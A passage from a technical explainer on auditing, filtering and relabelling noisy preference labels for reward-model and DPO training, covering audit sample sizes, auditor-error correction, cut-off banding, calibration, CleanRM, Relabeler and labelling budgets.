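These margins assume that the developer fixed the sample size in advance. A developer who looks at the result after every label and stops once it seems clear will be wrong more often than the margin implies. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (Lin, Krever and colleagues, 2026) gives a method that stays valid no matter when the developer stops. The developer checks more records from large groups with uncertain error rates, then reweights the results to correct for the uneven sampling. On 33,403 wildlife records, the method needed a median of 603 checks to estimate the error rate to within 2 points, compared with 4,021 for an earlier method with the same kind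 of guarantee. In preference data, the groups could be topics or annotators.

A developer learns little about a rare attack from a random audit. If an attacker has flipped 0.5% of the labels, as in Shi and colleagues' experiment, a sample of 200 from the whole dataset will contain about one flipped label. If the developer finds none, they can conclude only that the flipped share is probably below 1.5%. That limit is loose for a defence such as Trim-K, which loses useful data when the developer overestimates the number of flips.

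### When the auditors make mistakes

Auditors' mistakes push the measured share towards 50%. If they mislabel a share a of comparisons, whether or not the original label was right, then

true flipped share = (measured share − a) / (1 − 2a)

If a is 10%, a measured 25% means a true share of about 19%, and the margin grows from 6 points to 7.5. Liu and colleagues found that people without AI tools had an error rate of 19% on objective comparisons. If a were that high, a measured 25% would mean a true share of about 10%, give or take 10 points.

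This is a simple case of the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which allows different error rates for right and wrong labels. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for correcting AI judges' scores. The error rates can come from a calibration set of items with known answers, as in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026).

A developer deciding whether to delete a flagged batch can often skip the correction. If the same auditors check both the batch and a sample of the whole dataset, their errors multiply both sides of the break-even rule by 1 − 2a, and this factor cancels. This works only if they err equally often in both samples. Flagged comparisons are often harder, so auditors may make more mistakes on them, which would make the batch look worse than it is. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) describes a similar problem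 in comparing two AI models. If the judge is less accurate on one of them, applying the same correction to both can make the worse model look better.

Song, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, tested a filter that flags labels conflicting with those on similar prompts. The filter found 70 suspect pairs from top-rated HelpSteer2 responses, and an AI auditor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, confirmed errors in 18. In a control group of 70 random pairs that the filter had not flagged, the auditor confirmed errors in only 4. The control was needed because an auditor that confirms errors too readily could have found many in any group.

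Flagged pairs were therefore 4.5 times as likely to contain a confirmed error, but about three-quarters of them had none. On HH-RLHF, the error rate among flagged labels was 2.2 times the rate in the whole dataset. If 13% of that dataset's labels are wrong, as the blind recheck suggested, about 29% of the flagged labels would be wrong, slightly below the break-even share of 31.5%. Reversing or deleting flagged labels before DPO training raised accuracy by only 0.5 to 0.6 percentage points, which is unsurprising so close to break-even.

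### Finding the cut-off

Part of a batch may be worth deleting even if the batch as a whole is clean enough to keep. To find that part, a developer can rank the comparisons by suspicion, divide them into bands and audit each band. Suppose the 100,000 comparisons have a flip rate of 20%, and audits of the four most suspect bands, each containing 5,000 comparisons, give these results.

| Band | Flipped share | Break-even share at this point | Effective sample size after deleting this band and those above |
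|---|---|---|---|
| Most suspect | 70% | 35.0% | 40,460 |
| Second | 50% | 33.7% | 42,710 |
| Third | 35% | 32.8% | 43,060 |
| Fourth | 25% | 32.2% | 42,050 |

The best cut-off is after the third band, which means deleting 15% of the data. Reversing the labels in the first band instead of deleting them raises the total further, to about 43,400.

Auditing 100 comparisons in each of the four bands takes 400 labels and gives a margin of error of about 9 points per band. The audit could easily put the third band on the wrong side of the threshold, but keeping that band would lower the effective sample size by less than 1%. The first and fourth bands, where mistakes would do more harm, are easier to classify.

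### Calibrating the scores behind the filter

Banding works well only if the filter ranks wrong labels above hard comparisons. In ordinary classification, a few trusted labels can improve that ranking. In *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples*, Chibane, George and colleagues (2025) tested four error detectors on 19 text and tabular datasets, with and without calibration, which adjusts the underlying model's confidence to match its accuracy. Before calibration, the detectors removed rare classes faster than common ones because the model was less confident about the rare classes. After calibration, they removed both at about the same pace, and classifiers trained on the filtered data had significantly lower test loss.

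Calibration began to help with a few dozen held-out examples, and examples beyond the first few hundred added little. Most of the benefit disappeared when the calibration labels contained the same kinds of errors as the training labels, though the results were not significantly worse than without calibration.

The finding needs some adapting for reward models. Rescaling every reward gap by the same factor does not change the order of the comparisons, so a filter that deletes the lowest 20% would still delete the same ones, but calibrating each topic separately can change the order.

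Suppose a reward model is 90% confident about both everyday and medical comparisons, but trusted labels show that honest annotators agree with it on 90% of the everyday ones and only 60% of the medical ones. If 10% of all labels are flipped at random, a label that contradicts the model has a 50% chance of being flipped on an everyday comparison but only a 14% chance on a medical one. A filter that used this information would keep far more labels like the correct one in the drug-dose example.

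### How CleanRM estimates a separate error rate for each item

An audit gives one flip rate for a whole batch. *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, October 2026) uses trusted labels to estimate rates for each item. Each label calls a single response good or bad, so the method needs two rates per response: μ, the chance that annotators call it bad if it is good, and ν, the chance that they call it good if it is bad.

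Noisy labels alone can't reveal these rates. If annotators call 30% of similar responses bad, they may be misjudging good responses, or 30% of the responses may really be bad. CleanRM uses trusted labels to separate the two possibilities:

1. A small network estimates μ and ν for each response from its features.
2. The method turns each noisy label r, which is 1 for good and 0 for bad, into an estimate of the true label, (r − ν)/(1 − μ − ν).
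3. Optimal transport, which SelectiveRM also uses, matches these estimates to the trusted labels. A match costs more if the labels differ or the responses are dissimilar.
4. The network changes its estimates of μ and ν to lower the total cost, and the process repeats.
5. A reward model then trains on the noisy labels, with a loss correction based on each response's own rates.

With μ at 0.1 and ν at 0.3, step 2 turns a "good" label into 1.17 and a "bad" label into −0.5. Neither value is a possible true label, but they average to the true label, which is 0.9 × 1.17 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 1 for a good response and 0.3 × 1.17 − 0.7 × 0.5 = 0 for a bad one. If μ and ν are equal, the correction in step 5 has the same form as robust DPO's.

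Pan and colleagues prove that the corrected loss equals the clean loss on average if the rates are exactly right and μ + ν is below 1 for every response. They also prove that the estimated rates approach the true ones under stronger conditions, including that the recovered labels come to match the true ones in distribution and that every small neighbourhood of similar responses contains both good and bad ones. The last condition seems unlikely to hold in cases such as a cluster of near-identical refusals that are all good.

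In the experiments, the researchers kept 5% of the training labels clean and corrupted the rest at rates that varied by response. The table gives R² on clean test labels, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
| CleanRM with one rate for all items | 0.100 | 0.423 | 0.689 |
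| SelectiveRM, no trusted labels | 0.286 | 0.458 | 0.769 |
| TrainRef, the best rival with trusted labels | 0.291 | 0.470 | 0.771 |
| CleanRM | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

Most of the gain came from letting the rates vary. Trusted labels did not guarantee success. On every dataset, SelectiveRM beat at least six of the eight rival methods that used them. CleanRM also never had the lowest mean absolute error, a measure that penalises large mistakes less heavily.

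The researchers then reduced the clean set on two of the datasets. On UltraFeedback, results stopped improving once the clean set reached about 60% of its original size, or 3% of the training data. Its size made little difference when 5% of labels were wrong but a clear difference at 15%. Even with 1% of the data clean and 20% noise in the rest, R² stayed above 0.47 on UltraFeedback and above 0.80 on PKU-SafeRLHF.

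These results probably overstate how well the method would work in practice. The trusted labels were correct by construction, but real auditors make mistakes, and a random 1% sample may include very few examples of a rare topic. Pan and colleagues leave extending the method to comparisons for future work.

### Repairing labels automatically

If most suspect labels are wrong, reversing them keeps data that deletion would lose. *A Data-Centric Framework for Detecting and Correcting Corrupted Labels* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) automates label correction for ordinary classification with a system called Relabeler. Relabeler first accepts labels that match the majority among similar items. It trains a model on those, accepts any other labels that match the model's predictions, and repeats until it finds no more. For each remaining item, it picks the most probable true label based on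 the item's features and how annotators tend to mislabel such items.

The researchers corrupted 20% of the labels in five datasets, with some items more prone to errors than others.

| Dataset | Changed labels that ended up right | Labels still wrong after repair |
|---|---|---|
| Clickbait headlines | 96% | 1.7% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 85% | 4.0% |
| News topics | 77% | 6.8% |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 38% | 20.3% |
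| Source code | 33% | 19.9% |

On the last two, the repair left about as many errors as before. A comparison has only two possible labels, so a repair that is right less than half the time makes the dataset worse. Checking 100 of the changed labels by hand would easily distinguish a 96% success rate from a 33% one.

People can also correct labels, and asking them more than once helps if their mistakes are independent. With a 10% error rate, the chance of three wrong labels in a row is 0.1%. *Deep Active Re-Labeling* (2026) uses this reasoning to justify asking the same expert repeatedly. But repetition doesn't help if the expert consistently misreads the instructions.

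### The control experiment a filter needs

An audit checks the labels, but to find out whether deletion improves the model, a developer has to train at least three versions: one on all the comparisons, one on the filtered set, and one on a random subset of the same size as the filtered set. The filtered version has to beat the one trained on everything, and the version trained on the random subset shows how much of any gain comes from using less data.

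A filter can also help by changing the mix of topics. If it deletes half the cooking questions and no medical ones, the model may get better at medicine even if every deleted label was right. Training on a second random subset, with the same number of comparisons from each topic as the filtered set, would test for this.

All the versions need to be tested on the same trusted labels, which must not be filtered. If two reward models disagree on 10% of test comparisons, 1,000 labels are enough to measure the difference in their accuracy to within about 2 points. Detecting a half-point difference takes about 15,000 labels, so an audit needs far fewer labels to choose between similar cut-offs.

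Chibane and colleagues included a random-deletion control, and also trained on a perfectly filtered dataset and on the full dataset with every label corrected. Perfect filtering shows the most that deletion could achieve, so if it barely improves on training with the unfiltered data, a better filter isn't worth building.

The developer should also check what share of each annotator group's labels the filter keeps on each topic, because a group's overall share can hide losses on one topic. In the bereavement example, the filter kept 89% of the minority's labels overall but only 2% of those on bereavement. Measuring how accurately the filter catches bad annotators does not replace this check, because Fleisig and colleagues found that methods with nearly equal accuracy differed widely in how many honest dissenters they removed.

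If retention is low somewhere, the next audit labels should be collected there, preferably from people in the affected group. Song and colleagues protect rare prompts more directly, by exempting a comparison from deletion if it is among the 15 nearest neighbours of only a few others.

### Dividing a labelling budget

Suppose a developer can afford 1,000 careful labels for the dataset of 100,000 comparisons, 20% of which are flipped. If none of the careful labels are flipped, the effective-sample-size formula gives these gains.

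| Use of 1,000 careful labels | Gain in effective sample size |
|---|---|
| Label new comparisons | 840 |
| Relabel random comparisons | 480 |
| Relabel flagged comparisons, 25% flipped | 600 |
| Relabel flagged comparisons, 50% flipped | 1,210 |

Relabelling flagged comparisons is better than buying new ones when more than 35% of the flagged labels are flipped. The threshold is the same as for deletion because relabelling a comparison amounts to deleting the old label and adding a clean one. New comparisons also require new prompts and responses, which the table does not include, but they can cover subjects the dataset lacks.

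Audits come first because they can prevent a much larger loss. In the opening example, the developer used 200 labels for an audit and avoided deleting a batch worth about 2,400 effective labels, so each audit label saved about 12. The benefit of adding more audit labels then falls quickly, since halving the margin of error takes four times as many. The audit labels can also replace the originals in the training set, as long as the developer doesn't use them for testing.

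The audit also helps set the relabelling budget. *ACT as Human* (2025) recommends measuring the annotators' error rate, budgeting to relabel that share of the data, and adding a buffer for errors the detector ranks too low. In its tests, a 10% buffer nearly closed the remaining performance gap on four of six datasets.

*RLTHF* provides the best evidence for targeted relabelling. It labelled HH-RLHF with GPT-4o, used a reward model to find suspect labels, and replaced some of those with human ones. Human labels on 6% of the data raised reward-model accuracy from 74.7% to 89.6%. The gain per human label was almost 16 times that from random relabelling. Models trained with DPO on the resulting data won 58.1% of comparisons against the starting model, compared with 52.5% for random relabelling.

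Targeting alone was not enough, however. The researchers also repeated each human label four times and left out many of the doubtful AI labels. Without these two steps, five rounds of human labels raised accuracy only from 75.0% to 75.8%, while the full method reached 87.7%. The human labels were probably too few to outweigh the remaining errors.

Liu and colleagues test the current reward model against their verified labels, find where it is wrong or unsure, and collect more labels on similar comparisons. This can reveal errors that the model shares with its training data.

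When the goal is to cover more of the dataset, one label on each of many items is usually better than several on each of a few. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) tested this on three collections of emotion labels. Spreading the labels over more items did better at all 15 budget levels, significantly so at 14.

Trusted labels can also set training weights instead of a cut-off. Driss and colleagues started with 33,000 ordinary comparisons and added as many as 6,796 expert-checked ones on science, mathematics and coding. They tested three uses of the expert comparisons: training on all of them, using all of them to learn weights for the ordinary data, and using 250 to learn the weights while training on the rest. The third approach gave the lowest test loss for every number of expert comparisons they tried.
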